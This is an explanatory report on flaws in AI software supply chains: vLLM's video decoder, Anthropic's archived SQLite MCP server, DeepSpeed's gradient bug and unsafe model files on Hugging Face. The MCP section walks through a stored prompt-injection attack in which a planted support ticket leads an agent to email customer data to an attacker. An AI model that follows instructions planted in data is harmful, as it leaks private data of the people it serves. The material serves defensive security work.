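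Cursor's browser may have had recent security fixes despite its old base. In July, Cursor used Electron 40.10.3 with Chromium 144, while the newest Electron used Chromium 150. Cursor staff said they continuously backport upstream security fixes, and Electron's maintainers do some of this for them. Electron 40.10.1, also labeled Chromium 144, already included 20 high-severity fixes from Chrome 148. But Cursor staff didn't list the fixes they had backported themselves, so users can't check the editor's own code against Microsoft's advisories. Windsurf's release notes at least give the Electron versions.

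### A video decoder inside vLLM

Inference servers have nested components too. When vLLM serves a model that accepts video, it passes each video to OpenCV, an image and video processing library. OpenCV's Python package contains its own compiled copy of FFmpeg, which decodes many video formats. A vLLM operator may therefore be running FFmpeg without having installed it.

There was a flaw in how FFmpeg 5.1 decoded JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames. A malicious video could make the decoder write beyond the memory reserved for the picture. The vLLM maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), places the flaw in the copy of FFmpeg bundled inside OpenCV, but it also mentions libopenjp2, a separate JPEG 2000 library, and doesn't make clear which of the two contained the mistake. Either way, the overflow was not in vLLM's code.

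The published attack also used a bug in vLLM itself. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory usually doesn't know which address to target. When sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error message that contained one of these addresses. According to the advisory, this cut the number of possible layouts from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine the leaked address with the overflow to run commands on the server. The maintainers rated the severity of the combined flaws 9.8 out of 10, though servers without a video model were not affected.

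CVE-2026-22778 mainly covers the leaked address. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes the leak as the vulnerability and the decoder overflow as something an attacker can combine with it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* also classifies the weakness as an exposure of sensitive information. Someone running a different program with the same OpenCV package would get no warning from this CVE, even though that program might decode videos with the same faulty code.

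The vLLM maintainers disclosed the flaw on 2 February 2026, the date in GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), and told users to upgrade to version 0.14.1. Python's own advisory database didn't publish its entry until 29 June, so a scanner relying only on that database would have missed the flaw for almost five months.

The advisory links to three code changes but doesn't explain what they do. If one of them made vLLM require a newer OpenCV, upgrading vLLM would also have replaced the faulty decoder. If they only removed the address from the error message, an upgraded server could still have the old FFmpeg, and an attacker who found another way to learn the address could use the overflow again. Operators who want to be sure should check the FFmpeg version in their OpenCV package as well as the vLLM version.

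## The SQLite server for AI agents: copies of code that is no longer maintained

Developers who copied Anthropic's SQLite server have no upstream fix to take, unlike the developers of Cursor and Windsurf, who only had to add Google's existing fixes for the browser flaws to their own products. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, the security company told Anthropic about a flaw in the server on 11 June 2025. Anthropic, which had archived the code on 29 May, replied that the flaw was "out of scope".

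### What the server was for

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and a client program describes them to the model and runs the calls the model selects (Kraishan, *Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

Anthropic published several reference servers to show developers how to build their own. One of them connected a model to SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single file. The package's page in the Python package index (PyPI), *SQLite MCP Server*, lists six tools that a model could use to read and change data, create and list tables, look up a table's columns, and add to a memo of business insights. Three of the tools accept and run complete statements in SQL, the language used to query databases.

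### How text becomes part of a command

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. The program puts whatever the visitor types between quotation marks in an SQL statement:

```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

If a visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database then tries to read "Brien" as SQL and reports an error. A visitor who understands why can type `Austen' OR 'a' = 'a` instead, which produces this statement:

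```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

Because 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every book. That does no harm in a public catalogue, but it would in a table of medical records. This is SQL injection, as in LlamaIndex's database modules, and the standard repair is a parameterized query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?", (name,))
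```

The question mark is a placeholder, and the program passes the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the statement before it uses the text, so the text can't change that structure. A search for O'Brien now works, and the database searches for the whole of the longer input as an author's name.

### The flaw in the SQLite server

Trend Micro found that the server put its input into SQL statements without using parameters. How serious this is depends on the tool.

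The tool for looking up a table's columns should accept only a table name. Theory Delta's *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check* (2026), an unsigned review, reproduces the line of code that inserts this name directly into an SQL statement. This is ordinary SQL injection, but a placeholder usually can't stand for a table name, so Trend Micro recommends checking names against a list of permitted tables. Theory Delta also claims that an attacker could use this line to add a second statement that deletes a table, but this is doubtful because Python's SQLite library normally doesn't run more than one statement in a single call.

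The query tools are harder to judge, since running SQL is their purpose. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) notes that letting users run any statement would count as SQL injection in a traditional application, but that agents often need tools this open-ended. Someone who can call the query tools directly gains little from injection. Injection is dangerous when a trusted agent writes a statement on someone else's behalf, for example to save a customer's message. If the agent copies the message into the statement, any SQL in the message may run too.

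Trend Micro's suggested patch lets the agent send a statement with placeholders and supply the values separately. It also rejects any statement that contains a semicolon, which separates statements. The patch protects the database only if the agent uses the placeholders. If the model still writes customers' messages into its statements, an attacker may not need a semicolon, because one INSERT statement can add several rows. The semicolon check also rejects harmless statements, because people and models often end a statement with one.

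### From a support ticket to an instruction

Trend Micro illustrated the danger with an invented support desk that stores its tickets through the SQLite server:

1. An attacker fills in the support form and hides SQL in the message.
2. The system saves the ticket. The hidden SQL creates another ticket, marked "open", that contains instructions for an AI model.
3. A support worker asks an agent to deal with the open tickets.
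4. The agent reads the planted ticket, takes its text as an instruction and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

This is stored prompt injection. The model receives its instructions and the ticket as text in the same context and may not distinguish between them.

In Trend Micro's example, the company checks "pending" tickets for malicious instructions, and SQL injection lets the attacker skip that check by creating a ticket that is already open. Without such a check, the attacker could write the instructions in an ordinary ticket. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes such a case involving Supabase, a database service. The database stored the hidden instruction as plain data, and the model later followed it, using credentials that bypassed the security rules. A parameterized query would have stored that ticket correctly but would not have stopped the attack. A support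 desk therefore also needs to limit what the ticket-reading agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve outgoing email.

### Three reference servers, three outcomes

Anthropic issued no patch because the repository was an archived demonstration. Two other reference servers had security flaws at about the same time. One gave models read-only access to PostgreSQL, a larger database system, and the other let them work with Git repositories. The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server Enable File Access* (2026) covers the Git server.

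| | SQLite | PostgreSQL | Git |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reported | June 2025 | November 2024, and again in April 2025 | June 2025 |
| Anthropic's support | Ended 29 May 2025 | Ended 29 May 2025 | Continues |
| Fix in the source code | None | 29 May 2025 | By December 2025 |
| Fix in the published package | None | None | September and December 2025 |

The PostgreSQL server ran each request inside a read-only transaction, which should have prevented changes to the data. But the server accepted several statements in one request, so an attacker could end the transaction and then run a statement that changed or deleted data. Anthropic fixed this in the source code on the day it archived the server but never released a package with the fix, so anyone who installed the package in the usual way still got the flaw.

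### Who should have fixed it

There is a good case for Anthropic's decision. It released the code as an example, and Trend Micro acknowledges that the code was clearly labelled as a reference implementation not meant for production. The Model Context Protocol project describes its servers in the README for the current collection as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions". The archive's notice, copied in Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search*, rules out any security guarantees or further fixes. If companies had to maintain every example indefinitely, they would probably publish fewer.

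The labels were not always so plain, however. In the January 2025 README, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol servers*, the introduction calls the servers reference implementations and then describes how they can give models "secure, controlled access to tools and data sources", with no warning in between. Developers also tend to treat a reference implementation as the correct way to do something. Shahar Tal, head of Cyata, which found the flaws in the Git server, called that server "the one developers are expected to copy". According to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), people "routinely" clone and deploy open-source MCP servers.

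Anthropic could reasonably stop maintaining a demonstration, and developers who put the code into a product took on responsibility for checking it, whatever the law requires of them. But one last fix would have taken Anthropic little work. It had made such a fix for PostgreSQL, though Datadog supplied the patch. For SQLite, each developer with a copy has to write the fix, as with the old vLLM engine.

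The vLLM maintainers published an advisory with a CVE identifier, but the SQLite flaw probably has no such identifier. Trend Micro's report doesn't give one, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) has no SQL injection category for the 24 MCP vulnerabilities it collected from CVE records up to February 2026, though it classes one as "other". Without a CVE or an equivalent database entry, a scanner would raise no alert even for Anthropic's original package. Searching by name could also turn up a different flaw. OSV's *GHSA 4j28 22qp rjcf* (2026) records an SQL injection flaw in a project called sqlite-mcp, but it is in a different function and there is no sign that the project copied Anthropic's code.

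### What 5,000 forks can show

Trend Micro reports that developers had forked or copied the server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and warns that many of the resulting agents are probably in production. The count can't show this, because GitHub users fork whole repositories and the SQLite server was one folder in a repository with many servers. The project's current README lists 20 reference servers, 13 of them archived. Someone who forked the repository for its Slack server would add to the count without running the SQLite code. As in the Software Heritage study, many forks may also be personal copies that nobody uses. Theory Delta repeats the 5,000 figure but gives no count of its own.

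The count also leaves out people who use the server without forking it. The PyPI page has instructions for running it as a Python package or in a container, and a developer can paste the file into a private project. The number of working copies could therefore be above 5,000 or well below it.

Even a working copy is not necessarily open to attack. One setup on the PyPI page connects the server to test.db, a file in the user's home folder. An outsider cannot inject anything if only the user's text reaches that database. The risk is much greater in a system like the support desk, where strangers write the text and an agent with access to other tools reads it.

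Download figures are a closer measure of use, but they are available only for the PostgreSQL server. Datadog reported 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025, after Anthropic had archived the server. *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, a post on the programming site DEV Community, gives 100,059 for November 2025 and 312,391 for one month in 2026. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so these are not counts of users either. They do suggest that people keep installing a server after it is archived.

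To make a better estimate, someone would first have to check which forks still contain the vulnerable SQLite code and which have been changed since May 2025. They would then have to read the code, because automated searches for injection flaws produce many false alarms. When Kraishan manually checked 42 command-injection findings from a scan of public MCP servers, only 7 were real.

### Repairs and attacks since 2025

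At least one developer has repaired a copy. *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, a post on Cursor's forum, announces release 2.5.0, dated 21 September 2025, of an extended version of Anthropic's server. The developer mentioned news reports of the original flaw and added parameters to the three query tools. The developer's own tests covered 11 kinds of attack. The parameters are optional so that existing queries keep working, but this means an agent can still write a customer's message straight into an SQL statement.

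That copy is no longer maintained either. According to Claude Marketplaces' *sqlite mcp server*, a rewrite in another programming language has replaced it, and it will get no updates after version 2.6.5. Anyone who switched to it for the security fix will have to switch again to get later fixes.

A fork of the PostgreSQL server got its fix much faster. On 9 April 2025 a Datadog engineer sent a patch to Zed Industries, which maintained the fork, and Zed released a fixed package the same day, 50 days before Anthropic fixed its own source code. Zed was fast because it didn't have to notice the flaw or write the fix, which were the two slowest stages, but few forks can expect that kind of help.

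There is no known public report of an attack on the SQLite server or a copy of it. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a company might not trace a data leak to a planted ticket or publish what it found. Attackers do target MCP servers. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker exploited a flaw in an MCP server run by the German web host Mittwald, read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. That server managed hosting accounts, and nothing links its flaw to Anthropic's SQLite code.

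## The DeepSpeed gradient bug: a shared error that changed trained weights

The DeepSpeed gradient bug is a correctness error, not a security hole. From late 2024 until May 2026, DeepSpeed releases contained a mistake that made some training runs discard much of what they had computed. The runs finished without an error message but produced worse models than they should have. Like the security flaws, the bug spread through code that several training frameworks share. It is harder to undo than those flaws because installing a fixed version of DeepSpeed doesn't repair models already trained with a faulty one.

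Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by the DeepSpeed bug in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They also described a smaller error in how several frameworks average their results, and argued that the two bugs distorted a series of published comparisons between training methods.

### Gradient accumulation

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training code calculates a loss, a number that increases as the model's output gets further from the desired answer. It then calculates the gradient, which has one number per weight showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Code called the optimizer then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

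Large batches give steadier gradients but may not fit in a GPU's memory. Developers therefore often split a batch into N micro-batches, process them one after another, add up the gradients and change the weights only once at the end. This is gradient accumulation:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ is the gradient from the first micro-batch, and g is the average that the optimizer should receive. The table shows an invented example with four micro-batches and two of a model's weights.

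| | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ | Correct average | If only g₁ arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight B | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

In the last column, the optimizer receives only the first micro-batch's gradient, still divided by four because the code is written to average four of them. Weight A's gradient has the right sign but is a quarter of the proper size. Weight B moves in the wrong direction because its gradient from the first micro-batch happened to have the opposite sign from the other three.

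The reduced gradient size probably does less harm than the lost information. Adam, the optimizer in the affected runs, scales its steps by the typical size of recent gradients, so gradients that are always four times too small lead to nearly the same steps. But the model learns from only one of the four micro-batches it processes, which wastes the computation spent on the other three. The gradient from the first micro-batch still points in a useful direction on average, so the loss falls and nothing looks obviously broken.

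### How a repair introduced the bug

Adam stores extra numbers for every weight, which takes up a lot of memory. DeepSpeed's ZeRO feature saves memory by dividing such data among the GPUs. According to DeepSpeed's documentation, stage 1 divides the optimizer's data, stage 2 also divides the gradients and stage 3 also divides the weights. If memory is still short, DeepSpeed can move the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory and update the weights on the ordinary processor (CPU offloading). The GPUs still calculate the gradients, so DeepSpeed has to copy them to main memory before the optimizer can use them.

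DeepSpeed's developers introduced the bug into this copying step while fixing an earlier error there. In September 2024 they prepared pull request 6550 (a proposed change to the project's code), titled *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*. It explains that a counter for the micro-batches had started at the wrong number. With four micro-batches, the counter ran 1, 2, 3, 4 for the first update of the weights and 0, 1, 2, 3 for every later one. The code also copied gradients at the wrong moments. The pull request made the counting consistent and changed the condition for copying.

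With the new condition, the code copied gradients to main memory only when the counter was 0, during the first micro-batch. The GPUs still added up the other gradients correctly, but the totals never reached the optimizer.

A comment on DeepSpeed pull request 6550 had already pointed out the problem, but the faulty code stayed until Limozin submitted pull request 7967, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. Its description links to the earlier comment, and the fix moves the copying command so that it runs after every micro-batch.

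According to DeepSpeed's release notes, pull request 6550, which caused the bug, first appeared in version 0.15.2, and DeepSpeed's fix appeared in version 0.19.0. Versions 0.15.2 to 0.18.9 are therefore affected. The package page (DeepSpeed, 2026) dates version 0.19.0 to 6 May 2026, at least 19 months after the pull request.

### Which training runs were affected

The bug affects a training run only if it uses an affected version of DeepSpeed with ZeRO stage 1 or 2, keeps the optimizer's data in main memory, and splits each batch into more than one micro-batch. A team with enough GPU memory to avoid offloading the optimizer's data would have got correct gradients from the same release.

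Limozin and colleagues name three frameworks that depend on DeepSpeed and could pass the bug on to their users: TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models; OpenRLHF, a toolkit for training models on human feedback; and LLaMA-Factory. Because the bug is in DeepSpeed's code, the frameworks' maintainers could have reviewed all of their own code without finding it. Users get the fix by upgrading DeepSpeed, provided they haven't pinned an old version.

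Some users, or at least some automated systems, still download the affected version, 0.16.4. In November 2026, pepy.tech's *deepspeed* page listed 104,900 downloads of it over the previous quarter, or 2.9% of the total. Another 8.4% were of version 0.15.1, which came out before pull request 6550 and so should still have the older accumulation error that the pull request was meant to fix. The six most popular fixed versions made up about 49%. These counts include automated downloads and don't measure how many people use CPU offloading.

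A team that stays on an old version can easily backport the main fix, pull request 7967, because it mostly moves one command, but the team would miss repairs to related code in version 0.19.0. One of these, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, covers training programs that control gradient accumulation themselves instead of leaving it to DeepSpeed. In those programs, the faulty code kept only the last gradient, rather than only the first as in the main bug. The developer who fixed it trained a tiny network with four gradient calculations per update and compared its weights with those from a run without offloading. Before the fix, the weights differed by up to 0.002, about twice the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. After the fix, they differed only by rounding error.

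Silent errors like these can survive for a long time because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. By contrast, an earlier mistake in DeepSpeed's gradient accumulation made OpenRLHF crash while training Llama models, and users soon called it serious and asked for a workaround. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this crash in a study of 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed and two similar frameworks, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. The three most common symptoms were crashes, failed installations, and programs that ran normally but gave wrong results. The study includes only bugs that somebody reported and fixed, so it probably undercounts silent ones.

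### The loss-averaging bug

The other error is in how training code averages the loss. When a developer fine-tunes a model on example answers, the code calculates a loss for each token in the answer. Every token in the batch should count equally, so the code should add up all the losses and divide by the total number of tokens. The faulty code instead averages the losses within each micro-batch and then averages those averages.

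The two methods agree only if every micro-batch has the same number of answer tokens. Nvidia's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains the problem with a batch of 16 tokens split into micro-batches of 10 and 6. Suppose the average loss is 1.0 in the larger one and 2.0 in the smaller one:

correct loss = (10 × 1.0 + 6 × 2.0) / 16 = 1.375

faulty loss = (1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.5

The uneven weighting of tokens matters more than the wrong total it produces. Each token should contribute 1/16 of the result. With the faulty method, a token in the larger micro-batch contributes 1/20 and one in the smaller micro-batch contributes 1/12, so the token in the smaller micro-batch has two-thirds more influence on the model's weights. Real answers vary much more in length. If one micro-batch holds a 100-token answer and another holds a 4,000-token answer, each token in the short answer counts 40 times as much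 as one in the long answer.

Training on several GPUs can cause the same distortion, because each GPU averages its own share of the batch before the code combines the results. The fix is to divide the total loss across all GPUs and micro-batches by the total number of tokens.

Limozin and colleagues trace this method to code for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers usually pack that text so that every micro-batch is equally full, which makes an average of averages correct. The method became a bug when developers reused it for fine-tuning, where answers differ in length. Unlike the message handler that SGLang took from vLLM, this code worked in its original setting.

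The bug was also a known problem. In October 2024 Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, wrote about the error in gradient accumulation, and Hugging Face published an explanation the same month. Hugging Face fixed its widely used Transformers library in version 4.46, and the fix reached TRL late that year, according to *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models. But verl had the error until November 2025, and OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had it in April 2026. Limozin and colleagues have sent OpenRLHF a fix.

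This is much like the spread of a one-day vulnerability. About 18 months passed between the public explanation and the last of these observations. But the CVE system covers only security flaws, so maintainers of related frameworks had no identifier to search for and no scanner alert to act on. They had to read the blog posts and recognise that their own code had the same error.

### Scores before and after the fixes

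Limozin and colleagues studied models that solve maths problems by writing out their reasoning. Such models are usually trained in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct answers.

To measure each bug's effect, they ran supervised fine-tuning in OpenRLHF on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using about 46,000 problems with solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. They trained it three times each with both bugs, with only one or the other fixed, and with both fixed. For comparison, they also trained the model in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed and by then calculated the loss correctly. The scores are averages over five maths tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

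| Training code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Together, the bugs lowered scores by 5.7 points, and fixing DeepSpeed alone recovered 5.1 of them, well outside the variation between runs. The effect of the loss-averaging bug is less certain. Fixing it before the DeepSpeed bug added 0.8 points and fixing it afterward added 0.6, but scores from identical set-ups typically varied by 0.2 to 0.9. With only three runs each, chance could explain a difference that small. The loss-averaging bug did make the loss fluctuate visibly more during training, and fixing it removed the extra fluctuation.

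The largest gain was on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, where the score rose from 25.8 to 34.9. MMLU-Pro rose from 43.8 to 49.8, so the damage extended beyond maths.

The close match with verl is the best evidence that the fixes are right. Two frameworks with different optimizer code, given the same data and settings, now produce models of the same quality. Someone could have caught the bug earlier by comparing the frameworks' gradient norms, which measure the gradient's overall size and which training programs routinely display. The norm was well below verl's in the faulty runs and matched it after the DeepSpeed fix. Without a second framework to compare with, it is hard to tell that a gradient norm is too low.

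### Published comparisons that changed

Several research teams had proposed replacing the standard two-stage recipe with mixed-policy methods, which combine example solutions and reinforcement learning in one stage. The teams reported that these methods scored higher than supervised fine-tuning, whether it was used alone or followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues compared five of these methods with a correct version of the standard recipe.

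The table gives average scores on six maths tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on five for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta. The scores for the mixed methods come from the original papers, except for ReLIFT's Qwen score and the Llama scores of LUFFY and ReLIFT, which Limozin and colleagues obtained by running the methods themselves.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
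| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |

The standard recipe now beats the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 points on Llama. A shortened version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 still scored 55.6 on Qwen and used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY.

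The 22.2-point gap doesn't measure how much the bugs lowered Llama's scores, because Limozin and colleagues didn't train Llama with the faulty code. They attribute much of the gap to Llama's limited exposure to maths in pretraining. A model that rarely solves a problem rarely earns a reward, so it learns little from reinforcement learning until it has been taught the basics. After correct supervised fine-tuning, Llama started the reinforcement stage earning about 60% of the possible reward, whereas with LUFFY and ReLIFT it never passed 30%.

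The bugs may also have misled researchers about what Llama could do. Earlier papers used a simplified prompt because Llama apparently couldn't follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full prompt without trouble, which suggests the model had been undertrained.

The five papers were not all wrong for the same reason, and the evidence is firmer for some than for others.

| Method | Source of its SFT baseline | Problem |
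|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | OpenRLHF with CPU offloading | Both bugs |
| Prefix-RFT | Scores taken from LUFFY's paper | LUFFY's errors |
| ReLIFT | LLaMA-Factory, exact settings unpublished | Probably the same bugs |
| HPT | Few details published | Assumed to be the same bugs |
| SRFT | The researchers' own training settings | A learning rate ten times lower than the others used |

Prefix-RFT got its faulty baseline by reusing another team's scores, which didn't require running the faulty code. SRFT's baseline was weak because of its training settings rather than a bug. When Limozin and colleagues trained with those settings, the baseline scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 with the settings from LUFFY and ReLIFT. Using the higher score reduced SRFT's advantage over supervised fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

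The optimizer bug lowered the scores on only one side of each affected comparison. The fine-tuned models were trained in frameworks that use DeepSpeed, while the mixed methods ran in verl, so the bug didn't affect their scores. If both sides had run in the same faulty framework, the ranking might still have been correct even though every score was too low.

Some of the original claims stand. *Learning to Reason Under Off-Policy Guidance*, which introduced LUFFY, reports an average gain of more than 6.4 points over earlier reinforcement-learning methods, and that comparison doesn't use the faulty baseline. SRFT still has the highest average on three tests of science and general knowledge, at 62.5 against 59.9 for the corrected standard recipe. Limozin and colleagues also accept that a mixed method might help if applied after proper supervised fine-tuning. None of the five papers tested this,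 because the methods were meant to replace the two stages with one.

The researchers behind the five methods are not known to have replied publicly. Publishing the exact baseline settings used in ReLIFT and HPT could settle most of the remaining doubt.

### Why a code fix doesn't repair the weights

An inference server stops running flawed code once its operator installs a fix, whether the flaw was a security hole or a bug that corrupted the model's answers. The effects of a training bug remain after the software is fixed because they are stored in the model file. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a run of several thousand updates builds thousands of slightly wrong steps into the final result. The fixed version of DeepSpeed calculates future gradients correctly but can't recover the ones that an old run discarded.

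No one can find the damage by inspecting the model file, because weights from a faulty run are ordinary numbers, unlike malicious code, which doesn't belong in the file. The model still works, but less well. The file may not record which version of DeepSpeed produced it or whether the team used CPU offloading. Anyone who trains the downloaded model further starts from the weaker weights, even if their own software is up to date.

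Further training may repair some of the damage, but the evidence is mixed. Limozin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on models from both faulty and correct supervised fine-tuning. The models from the faulty version started with lower rewards and finished with lower scores. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a fuller recovery in models fine-tuned on school maths solutions with deliberate errors. After reinforcement learning, they performed almost as well as models trained on correct solutions, however many of the examples were corrupted. But these models had learned from wrong examples, whereas DeepSpeed's bug kept models from learning fully from correct ones, so teams with affected weights can't count on a later training stage to fix them.

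### When to retrain

The first step is to check whether the run was affected, which the training settings usually show within minutes. *CroCo* reports a check of this kind, made after the bugs became public. Its runs used TRL and DeepSpeed with ZeRO stage 2, which would have put them at risk, but kept the optimizer's data on the GPUs. They also used Transformers 4.57.3, a version well after the 2024 fix to the loss calculation. *CroCo* concluded that neither bug applied and left its training set-up unchanged. The audit takes up two paragraphs of an appendix, and other teams could publish something similar with little effort.

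A team that has lost its training settings can't tell from the finished weights whether the bug affected them. It may be able to reconstruct the set-up and do two short runs, one with offloading and one without, using a smaller model if memory is tight. A large difference in gradient norm between the two would suggest that the bug affected the original run.

Whether an affected model needs retraining depends on its use. The case is strongest for research that compares training methods, because a difference of a few points can reverse the conclusion. Researchers should at least rerun the baseline, which often takes less compute than the new method. The case is also good for a model that other people build on, since every later version starts from the same weights.

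The case for retraining is weaker for a finished product. If a company tested its model directly and was satisfied, discovering the bug doesn't make the model worse, because the tests were run on those same weights. Retraining would probably improve the model, but the company has to weigh that against the cost of the run and of testing a new model. It may make more sense to fix the software now and wait for the next planned training run.

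Continuing the supervised fine-tuning with corrected code might repair the model with less compute than starting again. This seems plausible because the faulty run moved the weights in a roughly useful direction, but Limozin and colleagues didn't test it. A team that tries it should compare the result with at least one model trained correctly from the start.

### Safety training

Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, often with the same frameworks, to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A run that discards most of its gradients could therefore leave a model with weaker refusals than its developers intended. The loss-averaging bug could have the opposite effect. Refusals tend to be short, so in a batch that mixes them with long answers, the bug could give each refusal token too much influence, which might make the model refuse more often.

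These effects are possible, but the work on the two bugs does not show that they happened. Limozin and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion weights on maths, science and general knowledge, and DeepSpeed's description of the fix covers only losses and gradient norms. However, Limozin and colleagues warn that the bugs could invalidate findings in other fields that used the affected frameworks. Researchers could check whether safety training is affected by repeating the fine-tuning experiment with refusal examples in the data, then comparing how often models trained with and without the bugs comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

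## Hugging Face models: unsafe files and code that travel with weights

Developers sometimes store model weights in a format that can run code, or publish Python code alongside them. Either can expose the computer that loads the model to attack, whereas weights damaged by a faulty training run can't. Much of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026).

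### What a model repository holds

Each model on Hugging Face has its own Git repository, which usually contains several kinds of file.

| Part | What it holds | Can it run code on loading? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's numbers | Yes in a pickle file, no in a safetensors file |
| Configuration | Settings such as the number of layers, in a text file called config.json | Not by itself, but it can name Python code for the loading program to run |
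| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for splitting text into tokens | Usually not, though some tokenizers need their own Python code |
| Python code | The model's design, if the standard libraries don't include it | Yes |

Many repositories have no Python code because Hugging Face's Transformers library already includes the code for common model designs. The configuration only has to name the design. If a design is too new or unusual to be in the library, its publisher can put the code in the repository.

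### Pickle, safetensors and two safety settings

Older PyTorch checkpoints (files of saved weights) use pickle, whose instructions can call functions. To make a checkpoint run a destructive command when it is loaded, an attacker has to store an instruction to call a function that runs the command. The example of this danger in *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, wouldn't work because it pickles only text containing the command, and loading the file would just return that text.

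A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run. It begins with a list giving the name, shape and position of each of the model's tables of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. A bad file could still crash a loader that has a bug, but the format has no way to specify a function for the loader to call.

PyTorch's weights_only setting makes old pickle files safer to load without converting them. It limits the loader to the types and functions needed to rebuild weights. The loader still follows instructions from the file, so the setting is only as safe as the list of permitted operations and the code that carries them out.

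Turning on the trust_remote_code setting in Transformers lets Python code from a model's repository run, even when the weights are in a safetensors file. A user who wants to avoid running a stranger's code therefore needs to use a safe weights file and keep this setting off.

### When weights_only failed

In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even with weights_only turned on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.6.0. The finder's report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described loading files with weights_only as safe.

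The flaw also weakened the obvious fix for the adapter-loading flaws in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift. Turning on weights_only would still have left both projects open to attack when used with PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier.

A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public on 27 January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the restricted loader didn't properly check some pickle instructions or verify that the declared amount of data matched the amount in the file. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. CISA noted no exploitation in an assessment three days after disclosure, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747*.

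What a pinned version of PyTorch still risks depends on its age. The table assumes an official release without backported fixes.

| PyTorch version | weights_only by default | First flaw | Second flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 or earlier | Off | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| From 2.6.0 up to, but not including, 2.10.0 | On | Fixed | Vulnerable |
| 2.10.0 or later | On | Fixed | Fixed |

Debian's packages show how slowly fixes can reach frozen versions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a Debian security update for the first flaw, and OSV links to the announcement, which is dated December 2025, more than seven months after disclosure. In June 2026 Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed two packaged versions, 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable to the second flaw, although 2.6.0 had fixed the first.

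Commercial suppliers also keep old versions available. The change history of NVD's *CVE-2026-5241*, a later flaw in Transformers, shows that in July 2026 Red Hat was still listing repaired training images with "torch24" and "torch25" in their names. The names suggest PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5. The record doesn't show whether Red Hat had backported the weights_only fixes to them.

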